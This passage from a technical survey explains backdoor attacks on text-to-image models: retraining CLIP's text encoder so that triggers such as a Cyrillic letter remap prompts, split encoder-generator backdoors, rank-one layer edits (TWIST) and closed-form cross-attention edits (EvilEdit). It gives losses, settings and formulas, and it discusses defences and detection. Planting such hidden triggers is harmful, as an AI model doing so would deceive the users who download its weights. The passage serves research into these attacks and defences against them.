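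The trigger seems to work at least partly through cross-attention, even though the attack retrains the whole U-Net. Zhai and colleagues mapped which parts of the image gave most weight to the trigger token. These were the corner for the patch backdoor, the features that distinguish a cat from a dog (such as the nose, whiskers and ears) for the object backdoor, and the whole image for the style backdoor.

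In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues later tried other triggers with the same method. The sentence "I like this photo." produced the patch every time, but the patch also appeared for 7% of clean prompts, compared with none for the zero-width space. A trigger based on writing style, English that sounds like the Bible, worked only 28.5% of the time and misfired on 16.3% of clean prompts. They suspect that the U-Net can't pick up such features through cross-attention. But SemBD responds to the meaning of a prompt and changes only the cross-attention projections, so the difficulty may lie in the writing style or the training method.

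Further training doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor. After 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the corner of triggered images still resembled the patch, with an MSE of 0.068. Fine-tuning on normal images whose captions sometimes began with the trigger removed the backdoor quickly, but to do this a defender must first know what the trigger is and where in the caption it goes.

### Why small changes are harder to notice

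Users easily notice when a trigger replaces the whole scene, and *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* says testers would easily detect a backdoor that sends many prompts to one output. Naseh and colleagues chose details such as a top hat on Einstein or a yellow wall behind a president. They expect users to overlook these, which is plausible, but they didn't test this with users.

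These targets are also harder to measure, because a clean model sometimes produces them too. A single image of Einstein in a top hat doesn't show that a model is backdoored, since the clean model drew one in about 7% of images when the prompt contained both trigger words, "Einstein" and "writing". In the backdoored model the share was 47.4%. The backdoor triggered by "Chinese" and "eating" looks stronger by that measure, with an old person in 68.8% of images, but the clean model already drew one in 43.9%. That increase is well short of the four- to eightfold increase that Naseh and colleagues report overall.

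The CLIP score doesn't show whether the hat was added. For Einstein, it was 19.9 in both models, because an image can match the prompt just as well with a hat the prompt doesn't mention. Naseh and colleagues used the vision-language model LLaVA to check for the hat, and compared its answers with human judgements on 500 images across two of their backdoors. LLaVA's answers matched the human judgements on 90.4% of the images for the hat and 97.6% for a doctor's skin colour. An attacker may not want the added detail to appear too often, since users are more likely to notice one that appears every time.

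Automatic detectors have also had trouble with triggers that change only an attribute or add a patch. Zhai, Li and colleagues tested several detectors on a scale where 100 means perfect separation of triggered from clean prompts and 50 is no better than guessing. One version of T2IShield, an earlier detector, scored 95.4 on Struppek and colleagues' whole-prompt backdoor but 50.3 on their attribute backdoor. Another version scored 94.1 and 80.2. On BadT2I's patch, triggered by a zero-width space, the two versions scored 51.2 and 62.1. Zhai, Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to an assumption that the trigger dominates the output, so that changing the other words makes little difference. When the trigger only adds a patch, the other words still determine most of the picture. Their own detector scored 99.8 on the attribute backdoor and 97.0 on the patch.

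### The same operation as a safety measure

Struppek and colleagues also used their attack to make a model safer. They chose words associated with nudity as triggers and an empty string as the target, so that the encoder processes the prompt as if those words were missing. The training is the same as for a backdoor that adds a hat or mustache. The method affects only the chosen words, so a prompt about taking a shower can still produce a nude image.

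In *Buster*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a prompt's meaning as the trigger instead of specific words. They retrained the text encoder so that sexual, violent or hateful prompts produce the embedding of a harmless one, and they report a removal rate of at least 91.2%. To protect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, they trained on pairs with similar wording and opposite meanings. They put the safeguard in the weights because anyone who runs an open model can delete an external filter from the code. They call the result a backdoor. According to Lin and colleagues, T2IShield uses the same kind of remapping to repair a backdoored model, by mapping the attacker's trigger to an empty string.

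Defining a backdoor by its mechanism alone is too broad, because the definition would include not only all of these edits but also every personalised model. Personalisation teaches a model that a new word stands for a particular subject, such as the user's own dog. Two of the attacks in Lin and colleagues' benchmark use the same technique but attach the wrong subject to the word. The definition does have a practical advantage, since an inspector can establish that a chosen word changes the output without knowing who arranged it or why.

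If secrecy is what makes an edit a backdoor, removing "nude" is a safety feature when the developer discloses it and a backdoor when the developer doesn't. This definition covers much of the harm, since users who know about an edit can choose another model. Struppek and colleagues list people's names and propaganda among the things their method could remove, and secretly erasing a politician's name would be censorship even if the developer meant well. But anyone can republish the weights without the documentation, and under this definition the same file then becomes a backdoor. The definition also excludes models whose planted biases are disclosed. *AutoDebias* (2025) used Naseh and colleagues' method to build 17 models with biases such as bald heads and Nike shirts, as test cases for removing bias. It would be odd to say that those models have no backdoors because the paper described how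 they were made.

The clearest difference between *Buster* and an attack is intent, which matters for assigning blame. Naseh and colleagues point out that their method could make pictures of certain professions more representative. But nobody can determine intent from a model's weights, and people disagree about which intentions are good. For example, an art teacher who asks for a classical nude and gets a clothed figure may object to an edit that a school would welcome.

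A backdoor is usually defined as a hidden behaviour that a chosen input activates. This definition requires secrecy but not bad intent, so it covers an undisclosed removal of a concept even if the developer meant well, but not a documented one. Testing the model can show only that an input triggers the behaviour, so a backdoor detector may also flag a published safety edit. Someone then has to check the finding against what the developer disclosed.

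## Retraining the text encoder with text alone

Struppek and colleagues retrain the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 so that a prompt containing the trigger gets the embedding of a different target text. The trigger and the target are both text, so the training needs captions but no images.

### Teacher and student

The attack starts with two identical copies of CLIP's text encoder. One, the teacher, keeps its original weights. The attacker trains the other, the student, and later publishes it.

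Each training step combines two losses. The backdoor loss compares the student's embedding of a triggered caption with the teacher's embedding of the target text:

L_backdoor = average over captions v of d(T(target), S(v with trigger))

The utility loss compares the two encoders on clean captions:

L_utility = average over captions w of d(T(w), S(w))

T and S stand for the teacher and the student, and the captions v and w come from separate batches. The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, which reaches its minimum of −1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Training minimises the weighted sum

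L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

with β = 0.1.

At the first step, the student still matches the teacher, so the utility loss is already at its minimum and only the backdoor loss changes the weights. After that, the utility loss counteracts any change that also moves the embeddings of clean captions. The teacher provides the correct embedding for any text, so the attacker can use almost any collection of English sentences without labeling them. Struppek and colleagues used captions from LAION-Aesthetics, a set of captioned web images, and got nearly the same results with MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs.

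The choice of distance also matters little. Mean squared error gave almost the same results as cosine similarity, even though only mean squared error accounts for the length of the vectors, which affects the keys and values that the U-Net computes from them.

Neither loss involves the U-Net or any images, so an attacker could finish the training without generating any. Earlier backdoors in CLIP took far more work. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) targeted CLIP's image encoder through its training data, which requires retraining all of CLIP. According to Struppek and colleagues, that takes hundreds of GPU hours per model.

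### One caption, two kinds of backdoor

Suppose the caption is "A boat on a lake", the trigger is the Cyrillic о, and the target is "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". For a whole-prompt backdoor, the training program replaces every Latin o with the trigger, which gives "A bоat оn a lake". The student computes an embedding for this caption, the teacher computes one for the Rick Astley text, and the program adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer.

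The target is the same for every triggered caption, whether it describes a wedding or a teapot. These captions share only the Cyrillic letter, so the student learns to produce the Rick Astley embedding whenever the letter appears and to ignore the other words. It learns from the clean captions to treat a Latin o as before.

CLIP's one-way attention limits how closely a triggered prompt can match the target. The first word of the caption, "A", comes before the first Cyrillic letter, so its vector can't depend on the trigger. Moving that vector towards the target would also move it in clean prompts, which the utility loss penalizes. This is probably one reason triggered prompts reach an average similarity of 0.89 to the target rather than 1. When Struppek and colleagues dropped the utility loss, the similarity rose to 0.99, but the encoder no longer worked for clean prompts.

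An attribute backdoor changes less of the caption. The program picks one o at random and replaces it with the trigger. If the o is in "boat", the student gets "A bоat on a lake", while the teacher gets "A black and white photo on a lake", with the attribute replacing the whole word. If the o is in "on", the teacher gets "A boat black and white photo a lake", which is ungrammatical, but CLIP still produces an embedding for it. The target changes with every caption and includes most of the caption's words, so the student has to preserve the rest of the prompt and substitute only the word that contains the trigger.

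In the first example, the boat disappears because the attribute replaces it. To avoid such losses when changing an image's style, Struppek and colleagues added extra keywords to the prompt and put the trigger in them. An attacker who relies on a prompt tool could do the same, since these tools add keywords anyway.

The trigger can also be a whole word. Struppek and colleagues linked the word "male" to additional attributes. They also built one encoder with five backdoors that turned politicians' names into those of other politicians and celebrities.

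The same training can protect people's privacy. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, used names as triggers and "human" as the target, so that CLIP would no longer connect a name with a face. They tested this with an attack that shows CLIP photographs of a person and checks whether it picks the right name from a list. The attack succeeded for everyone they chose before the retraining and failed for all of them afterwards. With the retrained encoder, Stable Diffusion v1.4 no longer drew the actor Adam Sandler when given his name. They suspect that other ways of referring to a person still work, so that "Terminator" might still produce Arnold Schwarzenegger. They did not test this, but it seems likely, because nothing in the training connects a nickname with the name it stands for.

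### Two minutes of training and its side effects

Struppek and colleagues train their standard whole-prompt backdoor for 100 steps, each with 128 clean captions and 32 triggered ones, for a total of 12,800 clean and 3,200 triggered captions. Adding more triggered captions brought no further improvement. With 64 triggered captions per step, training took about 100 seconds on a single V100 GPU. Attribute backdoors take 200 steps.

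Other groups needed longer, but still under half an hour. When Lin and colleagues repeated the attack on v1.5, the whole-prompt backdoor took just under five minutes and the attribute backdoor took nine minutes. Jiang and colleagues took 28 minutes to retrain an encoder on an RTX A6000, using the training settings of their own attack.

To check for side effects, Struppek and colleagues used 10,000 MS-COCO captions to compare embeddings and another 10,000 to compute FID. They also tested whether the student still worked with CLIP's original image encoder by having CLIP classify photographs from ImageNet-V2 without training on the task. CLIP does this by comparing each photograph's vector with the vectors of the category names. If the student had moved the category names' vectors, CLIP would make more mistakes. Accuracy was 69.82% with the clean encoder and 69.24% with the backdoored ones.

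The weight β controls the balance between the backdoor and normal behaviour. For each setting below, Struppek and colleagues trained five encoders, each with a different target:

| Training | Similarity of triggered prompts to target | Similarity of clean prompts to teacher | FID | ImageNet-V2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| β = 0 (utility loss only) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.1% |
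| β = 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 17.55 | 69.3% |
| β = 0.1 (standard) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.85 | 69.0% |
| β = 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 16.39 | 65.8% |
| β = 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.91 | 8.8% |
| Backdoor loss only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

The encoders in the β = 0 row were retrained without a backdoor loss, and their FID and accuracy are about the same as those of the standard backdoored encoders. The small decline from the clean encoder on these two measures therefore seems to come from the retraining itself rather than the backdoor.

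That is weak evidence of harmlessness. In the row for β = 5, FID is better than for the clean encoder, although the embeddings of clean prompts have clearly moved and accuracy has dropped by four points. The accuracy test would also miss damage confined to the word vectors, because CLIP compares images with only one vector per text, the one at the end marker, while the U-Net receives all 77. Both tests also average over many subjects, and in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) found that such averages hide damage to clean prompts close to the backdoor's target.

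The attack produces a usable backdoor with any β from 0.05 to 1, so an attacker doesn't need to choose the value precisely.

### Thirty-two backdoors in one encoder

Struppek and colleagues measure the strength of whole-prompt backdoors mainly with the z-score, which rises as triggered prompts become more alike. They adapted it from Carlini and Terzis, who had used it to check whether images with the same small patch get similar embeddings. The backdoored encoders score about 102. If unrelated captions have a similarity of about 0.2 and triggered ones are nearly identical, that score implies a standard deviation of about 0.09, which puts the triggered prompts roughly nine standard deviations above the clean average.

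The score is a flawed measure of success because its formula does not include the target. An encoder that sent every triggered prompt to the same wrong text would score just as well. The encoders trained with the backdoor loss alone averaged 525, five times the standard score, although they were useless for clean prompts. Their score was probably high because clean prompts had also moved towards the target and become more alike, which shrinks the variance in the denominator.

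One encoder can hold many backdoors, each with its own trigger character. Struppek and colleagues tried up to 32, with targets drawn at random from a list of 35. As they added whole-prompt backdoors, the z-score and one of the similarities fell. Their text and figure caption differ on whether this was the similarity to the target or to the clean encoder. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly. The triggers still worked with 32 backdoors, and the images reliably matched their target texts, as measured with a clean copy of CLIP.

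Struppek and colleagues were surprised that FID improves as the number of whole-prompt backdoors increases. The experiments with β suggest a possible reason. If the losses of all 32 backdoors are added together, using that many has an effect similar to raising β from 0.1 to 3.2, and the table shows FID improving in that range while the embeddings of clean prompts drift. The improvement would then be a side effect of the backdoors' growing influence on the encoder.

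None of the measures changed much as the number of attribute backdoors grew. That makes sense because an attribute backdoor substitutes one word and keeps the rest, whereas a whole-prompt backdoor has to override every possible caption. Similarly, when Hintersdorf and colleagues replaced up to 64 names in one encoder, the embeddings of other captions kept a similarity above 0.99 to the originals. They also added a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values, which reduced the loss of ImageNet accuracy from 0.68 to 0.05 percentage points when 64 names were removed. An attacker could use the same penalty to make a backdoor harder to notice.

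### Where the backdoors fail

Struppek and colleagues sometimes had to replace several characters before a whole-prompt backdoor removed all traces of the original prompt from the image. This is consistent with CLIP's one-way attention, since an additional trigger near the start of the prompt leaves fewer words before it with their original vectors. The attacker's prompt tool then has to make more changes, and each one adds a non-Latin character that a filter could detect.

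Attribute backdoors sometimes fail on people with a distinctive appearance. For example, Struppek and colleagues could not force every attribute onto the actor Steve Carell. The image generator may be the cause, since the backdoor has at best the same effect as typing the attribute in the prompt.

Long targets are also harder to match. Struppek and colleagues tried five elaborate prompts from a prompt-sharing website, including one for endless stairs made of books leading to heaven. The embeddings of triggered prompts were much further from these targets than from short ones, but the images still followed the target texts, so a backdoor can evidently work without an exact match. Even at β = 0.005, where the embeddings' similarity to the target was only 0.71, the images matched the target text nearly as well by CLIP score as a clean model's images of the same targets.

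These results come from one encoder and one image model. Struppek and colleagues expected others to be just as vulnerable but left testing them to later work. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, have since applied the same two losses to the three text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.

### The same encoder in an image search

Because the backdoor is in the text encoder, it can also affect programs that don't generate images. CLIP Retrieval is a search tool that finds pictures by comparing the embedding of a query with those of images in a collection. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 whole-prompt backdoors, which they had made for Stable Diffusion, into this tool unchanged. They then searched LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for "A boat on a lake, oil painting".

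They ran the query 32 times, each time with a different trigger character in place of an o. The best matches showed the backdoors' targets instead of boats. As in image generation, the student gives the query the embedding of another text, and the tool finds the pictures that fit that embedding. This demonstration used a single query, so it doesn't establish a success rate for searches in general, but it shows that someone who checks only the image generator could overlook other programs that use the same encoder file.

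### A backdoor in two halves

A retrained encoder can make the U-Net draw Rick Astley, but not reproduce a particular photo the attacker has chosen. Jiang and colleagues' CBACT2I attack overcomes this limitation by altering the encoder and the image generator separately. When the prompt contains the trigger, the altered encoder produces a special embedding that causes the altered generator to draw the target.

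The attack is aimed at developers who assemble a model from parts, such as an encoder that understands anime terms and a generator trained to imitate the style of Midjourney, a commercial image service. The backdoor is meant to work only if the developer uses both the altered encoder and the altered generator. With only one of them, a prompt containing the trigger should produce a normal picture.

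The special embedding connects the backdoored encoder to the backdoored generator. It is the prompt's ordinary embedding with every entry of its first vector set to 2. Jiang and colleagues train the encoder to produce it for triggered prompts and to match a clean encoder otherwise. They train the generator with the same kind of two-part loss as BadT2I's patch backdoor, but with the special embedding in place of a triggered caption and the target image in place of a patched photograph. Training the generator requires images, so CBACT2I gives up the text-only training that makes the original attack simple. Retraining both parts in parallel took 63 minutes, compared with 28 for an encoder alone.

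Taken literally, the design conflicts with how CLIP works. The first vector belongs to the start marker, which comes before every word, so a trigger can't change it. The method could work if Jiang and colleagues count from the first word and put the trigger there, or if their encoder differs from the standard one. Their description doesn't make clear whether either is true, so anyone reproducing the attack would have to check that step first.

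One target was a fixed cartoon, which they compared with the generated images using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. They report that images from triggered prompts scored 0.94 to 0.95 with both altered parts in place. SSIM for the cartoon was between 0.93 and 0.96 across nine combinations of encoders and generators. When the target was the style of Van Gogh, a classifier recognised it in about 94% of the images. FID on clean prompts rose from 17.12 to between 17.69 and 18.24.

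The evidence that each half stays inactive on its own is stronger for the generator than for the encoder. With a clean encoder and the altered generator, SSIM fell to 0.11, so the cartoon did not appear, as expected, since a clean encoder never produces the special embedding. For the altered encoder with a clean generator, Jiang and colleagues show normal-looking sample images but report no measurement on triggered prompts. This combination is more doubtful, because the clean generator receives a kind of vector that was absent from its training data.

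The split makes the attack more selective, but it also reaches fewer people. Jiang and colleagues say they care more about controlling when the backdoor activates than about how often it does. A platform that tests each uploaded part with clean counterparts would probably miss the backdoor. Once a developer combines the two halves, though, the fixed cartoon is about as easy to detect as Struppek and colleagues' whole-prompt backdoor. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, one version of T2IShield scored 97.5 for the cartoon and 97.6 for the whole-prompt backdoor, on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed triggers and false alarms.

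## Editing a single layer of the text encoder

Retraining can change any of the text encoder's 123 million weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST*, got a similar result by changing one matrix in one of the encoder's twelve layers. They adapted an existing technique for correcting facts in language models.

### A layer as a lookup table

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. It consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. In CLIP's text encoder, the first matrix expands the 768 numbers at each position to 3,072, and the second reduces these to 768, which the layer adds to the position's vector.

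Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second matrix of a feed-forward network as a lookup table. The input is a key representing the subject of the text, and the output is a value that holds what the model has learned about that subject. (These are not the keys and values of cross-attention.) In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key would represent the Space Needle and the value would help the model predict "Seattle". They traced how GPT-2 XL recalls 1,000 facts and found that the feed-forward networks in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name.

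Their editing method, ROME, rewrites one entry in the table. It puts 50 random openings in front of the subject and averages the resulting keys, so that the edit doesn't depend on one sentence. It then searches for an output that makes the model predict the new answer, such as "Paris", and uses a formula to change the matrix so that the key produces that output. In tests, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 96.4% of reworded prompts.

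### What "rank one" means

ROME's formula adds a rank-one matrix to the existing weights. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers u multiplied by a row of numbers vᵀ, so all its rows are multiples of vᵀ. For example, if u is (5, 10) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the product uvᵀ has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), and the second row is twice the first.

Adding uvᵀ to a layer's matrix changes the output by u times the dot product of v and the input:

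- For the input (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1 and the output changes by the full (5, 10).
- For (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v, the dot product is 0 and nothing changes.
- For (1, 0), which partly resembles v, the dot product is 0.6 and the output changes by (3, 6).

So v determines which inputs the edit affects, and u determines what it adds to the output. The risk is that the edit also affects inputs that only resemble the chosen one. ROME reduces this risk through its choice of v:

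W′ = W + uvᵀ, with v = C⁻¹k and u = (o − Wk)/(vᵀk)

The key is k, and o is the output the editor wants for it. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions are common among the layer's ordinary inputs. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns v away from those directions. In the small example, if most other inputs were close to (1, 0), v would be close to (0, 1.25), apart from a scaling factor. The key (0.6, 0.8) would still get the full change, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but (1, 0) would get almost none.

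### From correcting facts to planting a backdoor

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) applied this idea to the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4. One of its edits made the model draw an avocado when asked for an apple. They searched for an output vector that would bring the embedding of "apple" close to that of "avocado" and keep it away from those of other texts, then inserted the vector with ROME's formula.

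TWIST uses nearly the same procedure to plant a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is "dog" and the target is "cat". The program puts "dog" into about ten contexts, such as "a beautiful photograph of {}", and averages the inputs to the chosen matrix in the seventh layer. This average is k, and scaling it to length 1 gives v. The embedding of "cat" comes from a clean copy of the encoder.

Next, the program adds a vector δ, which starts at zero, to the matrix's output for the trigger. It adjusts δ until the trigger's embedding, after passing through the remaining layers, is close to the target's. In simplified form, it minimises

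average over contexts c of ‖E(c with trigger) − T(target)‖² + λ × size of the change

where E is the encoder under attack, T is the clean copy and λ is 0.1. Finally, it sets u = δ/(vᵀk) and computes the new matrix E′ = E + uvᵀ. The division ensures that the trigger's average input produces exactly the change δ. (Li and colleagues' printed algorithm swaps the letters u and v.)

The method that Li and colleagues call training-free takes up to 100 rounds of optimisation, which adjust only the 768 numbers in δ. The formula then changes the weights in one step. The method is "data-free" in the sense that it uses a few sentence templates instead of the collection of captions needed for retraining.

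TWIST's printed algorithm stops the optimisation when a softmax probability exceeds 0.99, but it doesn't list the alternatives that the softmax compares with the target, which anyone reproducing it would need. ReFACT compares the target with other texts and uses the same threshold, learning rate and maximum number of rounds, so TWIST probably does something similar.

TWIST also leaves out ROME's C⁻¹, so v is the direction of the trigger's average input. TWIST therefore doesn't need Wikipedia text, but it loses the protection for similar inputs. The penalty on the size of the change only partly compensates, because it limits the edit as a whole without distinguishing between inputs. The penalty does help on clean prompts. When Li and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1, LPIPS fell considerably and the success rate hardly changed.

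### Results on Stable Diffusion v1.5

Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 91% over five pairs of trigger and target. Their detailed results give no rate for the fifth pair, which turns a cartoon style into impressionism, so the average covers only the four pairs of objects. For each pair, they generated 500 images from 50 prompt templates and counted the targets with an image classifier. The rate for turning dogs into cats is 93% in the detailed results but 100% in two other tables, so the individual figures may be off by several points.

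The edit takes 25 seconds and about 4 GB of memory on an A6000 GPU. It changes a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, or 2.36 million, but the 3,840 numbers in u and v fully describe the change. FID rose on average from 23.80 to 24.17. With five backdoors in one encoder, the success rate was 91.6%, and LPIPS was only about 0.01 higher than with one. One encoder could probably hold more backdoors, since Arad and colleagues made 90 edits to one encoder in sequence with only a slight loss of performance.

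In the main tests, the trigger is the object's ordinary name, so every request for a dog produces a cat, which a user would notice at once. Only its purpose clearly distinguishes the edit from ReFACT's change of apples into avocados. ReFACT had already edited the same kind of matrix in the same encoder, although Li and colleagues argue that earlier editing methods worked only on text-generating models.

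A rare character is a better test of a hidden backdoor. With the letter ô as the trigger, the success rate was 95.4%. Li and colleagues also show example images for a backdoor triggered by an added asterisk, and for hidden advertising in which "a cola" produces an image of Pepsi.

Li and colleagues checked clean behaviour only on general MS-COCO captions, so they did not measure false triggers on prompts similar to the trigger. ReFACT's results suggest that these could be a problem. Arad and colleagues tested related prompts that an edit should leave alone, such as "Prince Harry" after an edit to "The Prince of Wales". On one of their two datasets, the share of correct images for such prompts fell from 96% to 79% after the edit. On the other, it fell from 99% to 95%. TWIST may do worse without C⁻¹.

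### Is the seventh layer a bottleneck?

Li and colleagues call the seventh layer the encoder's bottleneck, where the most important alignment between text and images takes place. Their evidence is a test of layers 3 to 11 with four pairs of objects. Editing layer 7 had the highest average success rate, 91%, and success fell sharply towards either end of the encoder. They say this is because the later middle layers hold the most abstract features.

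The test shows that layer 7 is a good choice for TWIST, but it does not show that the encoder has a bottleneck there. The test leaves out three of the twelve layers, and its result may also depend on the optimisation settings, since a learning rate and a limit of 100 rounds that suit layer 7 may not suit layer 3.

Arad and colleagues searched layers 0 to 10 of the same encoder and found no such peak. On the validation set for one dataset, edits succeeded in 91 to 99% of cases whichever layer they changed, and on the other in at least 99.6%. Considering side effects too, they chose layer 9 for one dataset and layer 7 for the other. Lower layers worked best for edits to facial expressions. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement with TWIST. Arad and colleagues only checked whether an image was closer to the new description than to the old one, which is an easier test to pass than having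 a classifier identify the target.

Using a different method, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found another location, the text encoder's first attention layer. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, they added noise to the vector for a word such as "Van Gogh", which made the image ignore the word, then restored the output of one layer at a time from a clean run. Within the text encoder, only the first attention layer's output at the last token of the subject brought back the right image. Editing that layer with a formula removed styles and objects in under a second, while the same edit to any of the other eleven attention layers failed. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found no such single location in SDXL or DeepFloyd, so the result may be specific to models that use one CLIP encoder on its own.

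These findings can be reconciled if the best layer to edit isn't necessarily where the model stores the information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared edit success with where facts seemed to be stored in the language model GPT-J. ROME's average score for inserting a new fact was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. After they accounted for which layer ROME had edited, where the fact seemed to be stored explained only 0.1% more of the variation in success. They suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that has built up in others.

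The same explanation could apply to CLIP. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so by layer 7 the vector for "dog" already contains a lot of information about dogs. Basu and colleagues' formula makes a layer produce the output it would normally produce for the replacement text, which may not be enough to cancel what earlier layers have added. TWIST and ReFACT instead search for an output that produces the right final embedding, and that output can include a correction for the earlier layers. If this explanation is right, an attacker could use any of several layers, and a defender who inspected only the seventh could miss the edit.

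### What an attacker gains over retraining

Li and colleagues also ran Struppek and colleagues' retraining attack on the same pairs:

| | TWIST | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 93.0% | 87.4% |
| Car to cow | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Elephant to zebra | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| Cake to pizza | 84.6% | 88.0% |
| Average success | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| Rise in FID | 0.37 | 1.03 |
| Time | 25 seconds | 53 seconds |
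| Weights changed | 2.36 million | 123 million |

The success rates are practically the same. The improvement of 78 percentage points reported in the paper's abstract is over EvilEdit, which edits the cross-attention projections. Saving 28 seconds hardly matters to an attacker either. The comparison lists no training samples for TWIST and 635,561 for retraining, but that is presumably the size of the whole caption collection, since Struppek and colleagues' standard attack used only 16,000 captions.

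TWIST's clearest advantage is that it disturbs clean images less, at least as measured by FID, without needing captions to preserve normal behaviour. Restricting the attack to one matrix isn't enough to protect clean images. When Arad and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of matrix to turn the Tower of Pisa into the Eiffel Tower, the prompt "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" produced an image without the couple, and the Colosseum also became the Eiffel Tower. The rank-one edit avoided these errors. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen and colleagues train small low-rank additions to many layers of larger encoders, but they still use captions to preserve clean behaviour.

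Comparing the weights with the originals would expose either attack. TWIST leaves the more distinctive trace because it changes only one matrix, and the change has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this property can help identify the layer that ROME has edited in a language model.

The attacker's position is otherwise the same as with retraining. A victim still has to download the encoder, and the generator must be able to draw the target.

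Retraining remains more flexible than editing a single layer. Struppek and colleagues used it to replace a whole scene or add a detail, whereas all of TWIST's reported pairs swap one concept for another. Small details may be difficult for this kind of edit. When Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to give a celebrity glasses, the rest of the face also changed, and editing other layers helped only slightly or not at all. TIME, an earlier method that edits the cross-attention layers, preserved the face better.

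## Rewriting the cross-attention projections by formula

TIME, which preserved faces better than ReFACT, changes W_k and W_v and leaves the text encoder unchanged. These matrices are the key and value projections through which the U-Net takes in the prompt. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov published TIME in 2023 as a way to correct a model's defaults for details that a prompt leaves unspecified. For instance, to make roses blue by default, an editor can change the matrices so that "rose" produces the keys and values that "blue rose" produced before. Unified Concept Editing, or UCE (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2024), edits several concepts at once and preserves the concepts that the editor doesn't want to change.

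This kind of edit doesn't require the two texts to be related. Wang and colleagues used the derivation from TIME to connect a trigger to an arbitrary target, and called the attack EvilEdit.

### The formula for one trigger and one target

Let c_tr be the embedding of the trigger and c_ta the embedding of the target, and treat each as a single vector for now. W is one of the clean projections and W\* is its altered version. EvilEdit chooses W\* to minimise

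‖W\*c_tr − Wc_ta‖² + λ‖W\* − W‖²

The first term is small when the altered matrix maps the trigger to the same key or value that the clean matrix produces for the target. The second term penalises changes to the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The attacker doesn't have to search for the answer, because the expression is quadratic in the weights and has a single minimum. At that minimum the derivative is zero:

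(W\*c_tr − Wc_ta)c_trᵀ + λ(W\* − W) = 0

Collecting the terms that contain W\* gives the solution in Wang and colleagues' paper, where I is the identity matrix:

W\* = (Wc_ta c_trᵀ + λW)(c_tr c_trᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The inverse makes this look more complicated than it is. Before the inversion, the equation can also take the form

(W\* − W)(c_tr c_trᵀ + λI) = W(c_ta − c_tr)c_trᵀ

Multiplying the row c_trᵀ by the matrix c_tr c_trᵀ + λI only scales the row by the number ‖c_tr‖² + λ. Dividing by that number therefore does the work of the inverse:

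W\* = W + W(c_ta − c_tr)c_trᵀ / (‖c_tr‖² + λ)

Like the edits of ROME and TWIST, this is a rank-one change, so it also affects words that resemble the trigger. For a word with the vector x, the new key or value is

W\*x = Wx + s(x) · W(c_ta − c_tr), with s(x) = (c_tr · x) / (‖c_tr‖² + λ)

W(c_ta − c_tr) is the difference between the target's key or value and the trigger's old one. The edit shifts every word's key or value along this same direction, by a fraction s(x) of the full difference. This fraction is proportional to the dot product of the word's vector with the trigger's.

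Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, W is the identity matrix and λ is 0.01. The trigger is (1, 0) and the target is (0, 1). The edit moves the trigger 1/1.01 = 0.990 of the step from trigger to target, to (0.010, 0.990). It also moves a related word at (0.8, 0.6) by 0.8/1.01 = 0.792 of that step. If the trigger is "beautiful cat" and the related word is "cat", people who ask for an ordinary cat will also get something close to the target.

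### Protecting the words inside a phrase

Wang and colleagues address this problem with what they call a protected whitelist. When the trigger has more than one token, the program encodes each token separately and adds a term to the objective for each of the resulting vectors p:

‖W\*p − Wp‖²

The term penalises any change to that word's key or value. With "beautiful cat" as the trigger, the list contains "beautiful" and "cat". With a one-token trigger, it is empty. The solution is still a formula, but the share of the step that a word takes is now

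s(x) = c_trᵀ(c_tr c_trᵀ + Σ ppᵀ + λI)⁻¹x

A projection matrix handles one vector at a time, but it can respond to a phrase and not to its individual words because the text encoder has already mixed information from the words. The vector for "cat" after "beautiful" differs from the vector for "cat" by itself, and the formula uses that difference.

If (0.8, 0.6) is on the whitelist in the small example, its share falls from 0.792 to 0.021, while the trigger still takes 0.973 of the step. But the whitelist also changes the shares of words that are not on it:

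| Word | Vector | Share without whitelist | Share with (0.8, 0.6) protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | (1, 0) | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Protected word | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.792 | 0.021 |
| Unprotected word, equally close to the trigger | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.792 | 1.536 |
| Target | (0, 1) | 0 | −1.263 |

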